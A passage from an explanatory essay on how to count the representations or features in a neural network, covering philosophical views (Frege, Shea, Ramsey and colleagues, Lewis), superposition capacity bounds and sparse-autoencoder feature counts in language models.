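We could instead treat each researcher's explanation as a model and measure how well it predicts the network's activation vectors. An explanation with 16,000 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions has 16 million adjustable numbers for the directions alone, compared with 4 million for an explanation with 4,000 directions. But researchers can run the network on as many inputs as they like, and a difference in fit grows with the amount of data while Akaike's penalty stays the same. With enough data, the larger explanation would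 get the better score even if it predicted only slightly better on each input, so a preference for the smaller one would need some other justification.

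## Choosing what counts as one representation

The German logician Gottlob Frege explained in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) why a count needs an agreed unit. We can weigh a pile of playing cards without choosing a unit to count, but to give its number we need to know whether to count cards or complete packs. The pile has a number only under a concept, such as "card" or "pack".

Even then, some concepts do not give a number, because they do not determine where one thing ends and the next begins. Frege's example is "red". We can cut a red cloth into pieces in many ways, and every piece is still red, so there is no answer to how many reds there are. We can count cards, however, because half a card is not a card.

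In 2014 the philosopher Irina Meketa raised a related objection to psychologists who assume that an animal has the simplest set of cognitive parts consistent with its behaviour. She argued that they have weak grounds for calling one set simpler than another without a clear idea of how to divide cognition into parts, and with which tools. The chimpanzee debate seems to be an example, since each side counted fewer parts in its own hypothesis.

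Researchers can read every number in a neural network, which makes neural networks look more promising. But there are several ways to group those numbers into representations, and each gives a different count.

### Neurons, directions and clusters

Neurons are the easiest things to count. Two inputs produce the same representation if they activate the same neuron, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 1,000 representations. Counting neurons works well when researchers decide in advance what each neuron stands for, as in NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) describes each neuron in NETtalk's last layer as standing for one speech sound.

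It works less well in hidden layers, which lie between a network's input and its output. Researchers often take a hidden neuron to represent whatever the inputs that activate it have in common. Shea lists several problems with this. The common property is often a long list of alternatives that resembles no ordinary concept. Adding or removing one neuron changes the content of every pattern in the layer. And two networks that do the same task equally well rarely have neurons with the same contents, so their counts are hard to compare.

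Some hidden neurons are better candidates than others for counting as one representation. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, who trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on a logic problem and then removed one neuron at a time. The more specific a neuron's role was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it.

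If we count directions instead, we can include patterns that involve many neurons. Two activation vectors contain the same representation if both have a component along the same direction, even if one has much more of it. But "direction" is like "red" in Frege's example, because between any two directions there is always another, so even a plane has infinitely many. To get a number, we have to count only the directions that the network uses and decide how far apart two directions must be to count as two. We also have to decide whether opposite directions count separately. If one direction stands for hot and its opposite for cold, we count one direction if we allow negative amounts and two if we don't.

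We could also count regions. After training, the points for different inputs often form clusters. Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked for clusters in NETtalk's hidden layer. They paired each point with its nearest neighbour, then each pair with the nearest other pair, and so on until they had a tree. Its broadest division was between vowels and consonants, although the task was only to produce the individual sounds.

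Shea argues that clusters are the vehicles in networks like this, mainly because they help explain how a trained network can give the right answer for an input that wasn't in its training data. The new activation vector may differ from all the earlier ones, but it often falls into a cluster that formed during training. The next layer treats nearby points alike, so it treats the new input like the old ones in that cluster. If those inputs share a property that matters for the task, such as being a vowel, Shea takes the cluster to represent that property. If an input without the property falls into the cluster, the network misrepresents it.

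On this proposal, two activation vectors are the same representation if they fall in the same cluster. This leaves out the differences within a cluster. Shea accepts that later layers sometimes use these differences, and in those cases would add a second, finer level of description. But the number of representations then depends on the level of description. If we cut the NETtalk tree near the top, we get two clusters, vowels and consonants, and if we cut it lower we get more, until at the bottom each point is its own cluster.

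Two people who agree about how a network works can still count different numbers of representations in it if one counts clusters and the other counts directions. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggest that the term "distributed representation" covers two different ideas, superposition and composition. Composition means representing a thing by combining several features. Suppose a layer has seven directions, one for each of four colours and three shapes. If every shape comes in every colour, the layer's activations fall into twelve clusters, one for each combination. With ten features that can each be present or absent, there are ten directions and up to 1,024 clusters.

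### The days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (ICLR 2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues argued that some features need more than one dimension. They found that in several language models, the activation vectors for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activation vector to a different place on the circle, the answer tended to change to match.

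To see how many representations this is, we can simplify a little and space the days evenly. If we number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day k is at the point

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Someone who counts directions can say there are two representations, because it takes two numbers to give a position in a plane.

Someone who counts clusters will find seven, and a later part of the network could use them separately. Suppose a neuron measures how far each point lies in Monday's direction. Its value is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days. With a threshold of 0.8, the neuron responds only to Monday. Six more neurons could do the same for the other days.

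Engels and colleagues count the circle as one representation, because they treat a feature with several dimensions as a single feature if it passes two tests. The first is that we cannot split it into parts that vary independently. The plane that contains the dog and French directions from earlier fails this test, because whether a text mentions a dog says little about whether it is in French. The circle passes, because if the first coordinate is 1, the day must be Monday and the second coordinate must be 0. The second test is roughly that we cannot split the feature into parts that occur on different inputs, with many of the points on one line and the rest elsewhere. The circle also passes this test, because no straight line goes through more than two of the seven days.

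Arithmetic is another reason to count the circle as one representation. A simple way to add two days is to rotate the point by two sevenths of a full circle, about 103 degrees, which requires both coordinates.

A critic could reply that the seven days also occur on different inputs, so there might be seven features whose directions happen to be evenly spaced around a plane. That explanation needs an extra assumption to account for why the directions lie in one plane and follow the order of the week, which we would expect of a single circular feature. By Jansson and Tallant's reasoning in the last section, this assumption makes the explanation with seven features less probable, unless there is some independent reason to expect the arrangement. But counting the circle as one feature leaves out how many values it can distinguish, since a circle for seven days and a circle for twelve months would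 each count as one.

Later in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more complicated shape in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The activation vectors for different numbers of characters lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. They also found a set of features that each cover one stretch of the curve. We could count the curve as one representation, or we could count the dimensions it bends through or the stretches. The number of stretches is the most arbitrary of these, because any stretch can be divided into shorter ones. A larger dictionary might divide the curve among more features, which would be a case of feature splitting.

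This table compares the candidates, including contents:

| What we count | Two activation vectors share a representation if... | What this leaves out | Number for the weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | they activate the same neuron | patterns over many neurons | as many as there are neurons involved |
| Directions | both have a component along the same direction | how the directions are arranged | 2, or 7 if each day must need only one direction and no negative weights |
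| Clusters | they fall in the same cluster | differences within a cluster | 7 |
| Multi-dimensional features | they lie on the same shape | where on the shape they are | 1 |
| Contents | they stand for the same thing | how the network represents it | 7 days, and perhaps also "weekend" |

### Sixteen statements or seventeen

Activation vectors last only while the network processes an input. People also want to count what a network has stored, such as the facts it has learned. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that some networks have no separate part for each stored fact.

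"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" starts its argument from how people ordinarily think about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

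Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to tell true statements from false ones. It had 16 input neurons, four hidden neurons and one output neuron. They trained it on ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

If a computer program stored these statements in a list, each would have its own entry. Network A has no such entries. If each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network has 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and five biases). Many of these numbers contribute to each answer, and each number helps to encode many statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored representation of one particular statement helped to produce an answer.

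Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". Network B has no extra part for the added statement. It has 73 numbers, as Network A does, but with different values. The differences are spread across the network, so we cannot point to any of them as the seventeenth statement. Ramsey and colleagues also could not find anything common to the weights of the two networks that would amount to the belief that dogs have fur.

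They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily assume, but they do not argue that memory does work this way.

Critics have suggested several places to look for the missing parts. For example, the network might have a separate, unnoticed code for each statement. A computer can scatter the pieces of a sentence around its memory and still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such a code and that it would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one.

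Other critics identify each belief with a pattern of activation in the hidden layer. When the input was "Dogs have fur", the four hidden neurons of Network A had activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each of the 16 statements produces its own pattern, so we could count 16 representations. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, while a network has at most one of these patterns at a time. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about it. The critics could say instead that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions do last, but the same weights are responsible for all of them, so one cannot be active while another is inactive, as we suppose Clouseau's beliefs can be.

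Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, question a different step, Ramsey and colleagues' assumption that when the neurons and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Forster and Saidel offer a model as a counterexample. Defenders of the assumption replied that, in this model, only the parts that are not really distributed act separately.

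Shea's clusters are evidence against the claim that such networks have nothing in common, because two networks with different weights, and even different numbers of neurons, can have the same clusters. Shea would say they then have the same representations. However, a cluster is active only while the network has an input, and it represents something about that input. We may therefore be able to count clusters in Networks A and B, but they are not lasting beliefs about dogs. In a later paper, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea urges researchers to be explicit about what type of thing they think carries content.

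A lack of separate parts does not rule out beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares this to quantum physics, which does not support our ordinary picture of medium-sized objects but does not show that there are no tables or chairs. Hinton (1986) suggests treating distributed representations as a way of implementing more abstract schemes, such as a semantic network, a diagram in which each stored statement has its own node. If a neural network implements such a diagram, we can count the nodes. Ramsey and colleagues set this possibility aside because their argument covers only networks that researchers propose as rivals to such schemes.

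### Memories that share their weights

The philosopher Tim van Gelder calls representations superposed if they use the same resources. This sense of superposition is broader than the one in the first section, which requires more features than dimensions. In *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder describes it as standard for one set of weights to represent many associations between inputs and outputs. Networks A and B are examples.

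According to LibreTexts, van Gelder noted that superposition comes in degrees, and that the amount we find depends on how we define and measure the resources. If we treat the 73 numbers in Network A as a single resource, the statements share all of it, but if we treat each number as a separate resource, two statements may share some numbers more than others.

Representations that share weights can sometimes still be counted. A Hopfield network stores each memory as its own stable pattern of activation, even though all the weights can help to store every memory. If the network starts near one of these patterns, it usually settles into it. We can therefore count the stable patterns, and a network of a given size can hold only a limited number of memories.

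Even counting stable patterns can give the wrong number of memories, because in the standard version of the network the exact opposite of every stable pattern is also stable. A researcher who successfully stored ten memories would normally count at least twenty stable patterns. Without knowing how the researcher trained the network, we could not tell which ten were the memories.

### Beliefs as a map

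David Lewis, the philosopher who saw no value in quantitative parsimony, also suspected that there may be no definite number of beliefs in a person's mind. In *Reduction of Mind*, he imagines a sheet of paper that records, among other things, that one Melbourne suburb, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. If the sheet is covered in writing, we may be able to tear off a scrap with just that sentence on it. If it is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as that they are next to each other and something about their size and shape.

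Lewis thinks connectionist networks may be even less like writing. He compares them to a hologram of the map. If we break the hologram into pieces, the details blur, but each piece still shows the general arrangement of the suburbs.

If the mind stores information in either of these ways, Lewis says "beliefs" is "a bogus plural". People have beliefs in the way they have the blues or the mumps, and it makes no sense to ask how many. But Lewis does not think grammar settles the matter, and gives the example of "the shivers", which might turn out to be a real plural. Suppose one firing of some neuron makes a person shiver for four seconds, and during a long bout of shivering the neuron fires every two seconds. We could then reasonably call the effect of each firing one shiver, even though the shivers overlap. Similarly, finding a mechanism that added or activated beliefs one at a time would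 be a reason to count them.

Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, doubt that beliefs are like maps. The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" has a single content and doesn't specify the size of either city. Understanding it presumably requires a thought with the same content, so at least some thoughts have a single content too. They also ask how a map could represent the belief that sugar would dissolve if someone put it in this coffee, or a belief about what another person believes. These objections suggest that maps are not a good model for all beliefs, and that a mind might have a definite number of some kinds of belief but not of others. They do not show that every belief has its own separate state in the brain.

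We could still count each proposition that is true according to the map as one belief. A map of ten suburbs has 45 pairs, and if no two suburbs are equally far east, the map shows which is further east in each pair, so there would be 45 beliefs on this subject alone. Lewis doesn't object to talking this way, but a belief in this sense cannot be a separate cause of what someone does. If a person turns left because they believe Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, the cause is the map, or at least a part of it that also contains other information.

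### Counting contents instead

Counting the propositions that are true according to a map means counting contents instead of vehicles. This might seem to avoid the difficulties with neurons, directions and clusters, since we would not have to decide where one vehicle ends and the next begins.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a neuron or direction, and for a property of the input, such as being a curve or having a positive tone. The paper treats the study of each as a separate line of research. "This network has 16,000 features" could therefore mean that it has 16,000 internal states, or that it represents 16,000 properties. If two directions stand for the same property, the two counts will differ.

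Counting contents makes it easier to compare networks that are built differently, and it gives a sensible result for Networks A and B, since B learned one more statement. But it is less clear how many contents either network has. Network A learned 16 statements, but Ramsey and colleagues found that it also gave the right answers for two outside its training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". If we include those, it has 18. We could also count all 21 combinations of the three animals and seven things an animal might have in the training statements, since the network would give some answer to each. Or we could count only the 11 statements that it classed as true, which are the ten true ones from training and "Cats have legs".

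We also have to decide how large a content is. Suppose a network represents that Paris is the capital of France. We could count one content (the fact) or three (Paris, France and the relation of being a capital). If the network builds the fact from those three, we might count four.

Another difficulty is deciding when two contents are the same. Lewis discusses a man called Pierre who knows London under two descriptions without realising that they pick out one city. He thinks of it as pretty under one description and ugly under the other. His thoughts are about one city, but from his point of view there are two. Lewis argues that to predict whether Pierre will board a bus to London for a holiday, we need to know which of the two cities he thinks the bus is going to, not just that he thinks London is both pretty and ugly.

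The days of the week show why we cannot count contents without looking at vehicles. Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle, so a later neuron could separate them from the other days. If it measures how far each point lies in the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday, its value is 0.90 for those two days and at most 0.22 for the others. So the circle might also represent the weekend. If carrying information is enough for representation, the circle represents all 126 groups of days, not counting the empty group and the full week.

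The stricter standard from the first section also requires the network to use the state because of what it stands for, so it would give a smaller number. To apply this standard, we have to find the state and see what later parts of the network do with it, which means identifying vehicles before we can count contents.

The choice can also decide which of two explanations has fewer representations. Networks A and B have the same number of neurons and weights, so they tie if we count those, but A has fewer representations if we count the statements the networks learned.

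## Bounding the count from a layer's width

If we count directions, a layer's width (its number of dimensions) is not enough to estimate how many features the layer holds. Features in superposition can outnumber the dimensions, and how many fit depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate.

### Toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration that neural networks can learn to store features in superposition. They trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had invented, so they knew how many features there were and could check how many each network stored.

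Each input was a list of feature values. Each value was zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. If x is the list, W is a table of weights and b is a list of adjustable constants, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to store it. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to errors on more important features.

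One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were never zero, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

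Shi and colleagues use an even smaller case to show why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output 0 for the other, which gives an average squared error of p. Or it could store the features in opposite directions, so that the stored value h is the first minus the second. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both occur together. In that case they cancel and both outputs are 0, so the average squared error is 2p². If p is 0.01, dropping a feature gives an error of 0.01, while overlapping them gives 0.0002 because the two features rarely occur together.

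Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same kind of network with many more features. They used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active on each input, and varied the width. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, even though they all had the same statistics. One group had directions of about equal length. The other had directions of almost zero length, meaning the network had dropped those features. As the width increased, the network stored more features, until at a critical width it stored all 10,000. The number stored was always greater than the width.

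Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature adds a fixed error, whatever the width. Storing it adds interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with the width. The costs become similar at a width of roughly

k × log(m/k)

where m is the number of features in the data and k is the average number active at once. (Logarithms in this section are natural ones.) For 50 active features out of 10,000 this is 265, which still has to be multiplied by an unknown constant of around one. If some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first.

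Judging by the toy models, we probably can't get a count from width alone. Below the critical width, a wider network stores more features. In a similar experiment, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. But above the critical width, the number stored equals the number of features in the data, and widening the layer doesn't increase it. To know which case applies to a real network, we would need to know how many features its data contains, and nobody knows this for a language model. Guo and colleagues suggest estimating the number of features in natural language from the way a network's error changes.

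### How many directions fit

We can also ask how many directions fit in d dimensions, whether or not a network would learn them, if no two may overlap by more than some small amount t. We measure the overlap between two directions by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line.

One way to find many such directions is to choose them at random. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard version of the argument. Make each vector by tossing a coin d times and writing down +1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. Every vector then has length one. The overlap between two of them is the average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality,

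Pr(overlap larger than t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is at most the number of pairs times the probability for each pair, which is less than

N² exp(−dt²/2)

If N is exp(dt²/4), this expression equals 1. The probability of a bad pair is then less than 1, so there is some chance that the coin tosses produce no bad pairs at all. This could not be true unless a set of N suitable vectors existed. The table gives N for a layer with 4,096 dimensions:

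| Largest overlap allowed (t) | Smallest angle between directions | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 13 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The first row is useless as a guarantee, because 4,096 directions at right angles always fit. The formula gives a number that certainly fits, but more may fit. The other two rows differ by only six degrees, yet the number of directions increases about 20 trillion times. So the count depends far more on how much overlap we allow than on anything we can look up about the layer.

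There is also a real upper limit, called the Welch bound, but it only helps when the allowed overlap is tiny. For N directions in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give it as

largest overlap ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

In 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound limits the number of directions to about 6,900 if the maximum allowed overlap is 0.01. If the allowed overlap is 1/64 (about 0.016) or more, the bound sets no limit.

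Precision also limits how many features a layer can represent. A single number with unlimited decimal places could store any amount of information, so width alone does not limit what a layer can store. Suppose instead that each of the 4,096 numbers can take 256 distinguishable values. The layer then has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states. If exactly 20 features are active at a time and each set of 20 needs its own state, the total number of features can still have nearly 500 digits. This upper limit is valid but far too high to rule out 16,000 features.

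### Reading the features back

Small overlaps between pairs of features do not guarantee that a network can use them, because interference adds up. Suppose 50 features are active, each with strength 1, and each overlaps by 0.1 with the same absent feature. If the overlaps are all positive, the reading of the absent feature is 5, whereas we would expect a reading of 1 if it were present.

Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, in which activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions, from linear accessibility. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a weighted sum of the activations with fixed weights gives the feature's strength to within some error ε. They call each set of weights a probe. A neuron in the next layer starts by calculating a weighted sum like this, so the next layer can use a linearly accessible feature immediately.

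They then ask how many dimensions a layer needs to make m features linearly accessible on every input with at most k of them active. If feature strengths are between −1 and 1 and no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the total interference from k active features is at most k × ε/k = ε. Putting t = ε/k into the formula for random vectors gives a sufficient width:

d = 4k² log(m) / ε²

With ε = 0.5, we can only just tell a feature that is present with strength 1 from one that is absent. A layer with 4,096 dimensions is then guaranteed to have room for 28,000 features if five are active at once. If ten are active, the allowed overlap falls to 0.05 and the guaranteed number of features falls to 13.

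The probe for a feature does not have to point in the same direction as the feature. The directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap as long as the "cat" probe is at right angles to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe is at right angles to the "cat" direction. Garg and colleagues show that different features can even have nearly identical directions and still be accessible, so someone who merged all directions separated by only a small angle could count many features as one. However, separating probes from features does not avoid the factor of k² if all the directions and probes have length one and the readings are nearly exact. Each probe then has to point almost along its own feature, and different features have to be nearly at right angles.

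But the width must grow nearly as fast as k² however the features are arranged. Garg and colleagues prove that it must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k), provided m is large enough compared with k. They start with a table that has a row for each probe and a column for each feature direction. Each entry is the overlap between that probe and that direction. Perfect readings would need 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. But in a layer of width d, every row of the table is a combination of at most d basic rows. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal.

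One large entry is not enough to make a reading wrong by more than ε, so the proof applies the theorem to every sufficiently large group of features. Each group must contain a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Such pairs are then so common that at least one probe must pick up more than ε/k of interference from each of 2k other features. Each of these features pushes the reading either up or down, so at least k of them push it the same way. On an input that contains only k such features, the reading is off by more than ε. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe, as in a real neuron, makes little difference to the width required.

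Non-linear methods need far fewer dimensions. Since 2006, mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from a small number of measurements, have known that a width on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. Their method finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the activation vector. This recovers the features exactly if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. It works better than separate probes because it estimates all the features together, so it can set a weak reading to zero when a few strong features already explain it.

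With a million features and 20 active at once, k log(m/k) is about 220 and k² log m is about 5,500, ignoring constants. Guo and colleagues later found that the critical width of their toy networks grows as k log(m/k), even though those networks had only a single layer of ReLUs to read the features with. This is consistent with the result of Garg and colleagues, because they require every reading to be accurate on every possible input, while the toy networks only had to do well on average.

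Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows how many dimensions this requirement adds. If the directions are random, their overlaps are positive about as often as negative, so on a typical input most of the interference cancels out, and what remains grows roughly with the square root of k instead of with k. For any given set of k active features, Vompa proves that linear probes work with high probability if the width is on the order of k log m. In the example with a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 3,100 dimensions are enough, while the formula that covers every possible input requires about 88,000.

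All these results are better for calculating the width that a given number of features needs than for calculating the number of features from the width. The number of features appears inside a logarithm, so small changes in the other quantities change it enormously. In 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's formula guarantees room for about 660 million features if 20 are active at once, but only about 1,800 if 40 are.

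Even the definition of success can change the answer this much. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study a layer that has to work out, for every pair of features, whether both are present. They consider two standards. One is that the average number of wrong outputs should approach zero. The other is that all the outputs should be right with a probability approaching one. The first is stricter because a rare input can cause a great many errors at once, which raises the average. They also compare a fixed threshold for deciding that both features are present with the best possible threshold. When very few features are active compared with the total, the required widths are:

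| | Fixed threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors approaches zero | 16 k log m | 4 k log m |
| Probability of no errors approaches one | 8 k log m | 2 k log m |

An eightfold difference in the required width raises the number of features that fit in a layer of fixed width to the eighth power. If a layer had room for 1,000 features by the strictest standard, these formulas would give it room for about 10²⁴ by the loosest.

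We do not know which standard a real network has to meet or how it reads its features. A single layer is close to the linear case, but several layers together could read features non-linearly. Vompa points out that a language model might therefore hold features that a standard SAE cannot read, since an SAE's encoder is about as limited as a single layer.

### Estimates for language models

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tries to determine how much overlap to allow by measuring it in trained language models. These models represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding. Most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so Guha uses the usual overlap between their embeddings to estimate the allowable overlap in that model. The estimate is the average overlap plus two standard deviations. Pairs above this level tend to be related, such as "cat" and "cats". For Llama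 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the estimate is 0.0645.

A standard formula for random vectors converts this overlap into about 8 directions. Guha adjusted the formula to match simulations of random vectors and got 277. The formula derived above gives 71. Guha rejects such low numbers because the model has 32,000 tokens, each with its own embedding. That comparison is not quite fair, since many pairs of tokens overlap by more than 0.0645. But 4,096 directions at right angles would fit, so 8 and 277 cannot be upper limits.

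Trained vectors do not have to be random, so Guha also used an optimisation program to push up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as it could. The formula that best matched the results gives 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, a large extrapolation from thousands of vectors to millions. A simpler formula that Guha fitted to the same simulations gives about 2.2 billion, even though the two formulas predict the overlaps in the simulations almost equally well, with typical errors of 5% and 8%.

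Guha's estimates for other models with exactly 4,096 dimensions also vary widely:

| Model | Estimated tolerated overlap | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.0487 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0554 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0595 | 14 million |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0597 | 15 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0645 | 40 million |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0702 | 133 million |

The model with by far the most parameters has the smallest capacity. The contrast is even greater between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which both have 8,192 dimensions but have estimated capacities of 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million, respectively.

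Guha recognises that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Even these comparisons depend on the untested assumption that features can overlap as much as token embeddings do. For many smaller models, the embeddings overlap so much that the formula produces meaningless numbers such as 2 × 10²⁰.

### Room for features that may not be there

Even a better estimate of capacity would not give the number of features a network has learned. Guha says that room for 40 million directions does not mean that Llama 2 7B has learned 40 million features. A toy network with 4,096 dimensions and ten features in its data would store at most ten, although its layer has room for thousands.

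A layer's width can sometimes rule out an explanation. Suppose a researcher claims that a layer holds a million features, that any 20 can be active together, and that single neurons in the next layer can read all of them accurately on every input. The layer may be too narrow for all three claims to be true. The researcher could then keep the million features and give up one of the other claims, for example by assuming that some combinations never occur.

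The layer's width does not help choose between the two researchers' counts of 4,000 and 16,000 representations. If the layer has 1,000 dimensions, the formula for random vectors guarantees room for 4,000 directions with overlaps of at most about 0.18, and for 16,000 with overlaps of at most about 0.20, so both counts fit easily. The researchers have to look at the layer's activation vectors to find out which count is closer to what it stores.

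## Estimating the count with sparse autoencoders

To estimate how many features a layer stores, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on its activation vectors and count the latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did this for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million latents. The count is an indirect estimate because researchers choose the number of latents before training, and several other choices also affect the number they report.

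### From activation vectors to a number

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the network and record its activation vectors at one place. Templeton and colleagues recorded the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, halfway through the model. An SAE cannot learn a feature that never occurs in the text, so the choice of text matters. How the vectors are treated before training also matters. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the vectors from a network that controls a robot all shared one large component, which made up 88 to 95% of their length. With that component present, no sparsity setting brought the active count near the target of 50.

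Researchers also choose the dictionary size and the sparsity. The robot study used four times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same layers of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, and aimed for 80 and 160 active latents at each size. Counting every latent as a feature would give four times as many features with the larger dictionary as with the smaller one.

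Training then reduces the SAE's loss, which is the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights, as in the first section. Templeton and colleagues multiplied each weight in that sum by the length of its latent's direction. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every weight and doubling the length of every direction.

The number λ determines which features are too weak to count. Suppose an activation vector consists of a single feature with strength s, and the SAE has a latent of length one in that feature's direction. If the SAE gives this latent the weight f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. Weights cannot be negative, so if s is less than λ/2, the best weight is zero and the latent does not fire. With λ = 1, a feature with strength 0.4 would add nothing to the active count. Some SAEs have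 no λ. In a TopK SAE, researchers set the active count themselves by choosing a number k, and the SAE keeps only the k largest weights on each input.

After training, some latents never fire, and researchers call these dead. Templeton and colleagues ran each of their three SAEs on 10 million tokens and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any of them:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
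|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE may have only about 12 million live latents because of how it was trained, rather than because this part of Claude holds only that many features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to leave fewer latents dead, and some researchers now add a term to the loss that revives latents when they stop firing. The count also depends on the test for dead latents. A latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million, so a test on that sample would probably count it as dead.

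*Med-SegLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that outline structures in medical images. More latents were dead as the dictionary grew from 8 to 16 to 32 times the size of the layer, and the researchers chose 16 as the best compromise between accuracy and interpretability.

Finally, researchers work out what the live latents stand for. They usually collect passages on which a latent fires, ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, and score the description by how well it predicts where else the latent fires. The count depends on the pass mark chosen for this score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored descriptions for SAEs with 32,768 latents. A quarter of the scores were below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8, so a pass mark of 0.62 would give about 24,600 interpretable latents, and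 a pass mark of 0.8 would give about 8,200.

The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which 12 million are live and fewer than 300 fire on an average token.

### Eight dictionaries for one layer

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied the effect of dictionary size by training eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used the same text and the same sparsity penalty each time:

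| Dictionary size | Active count | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
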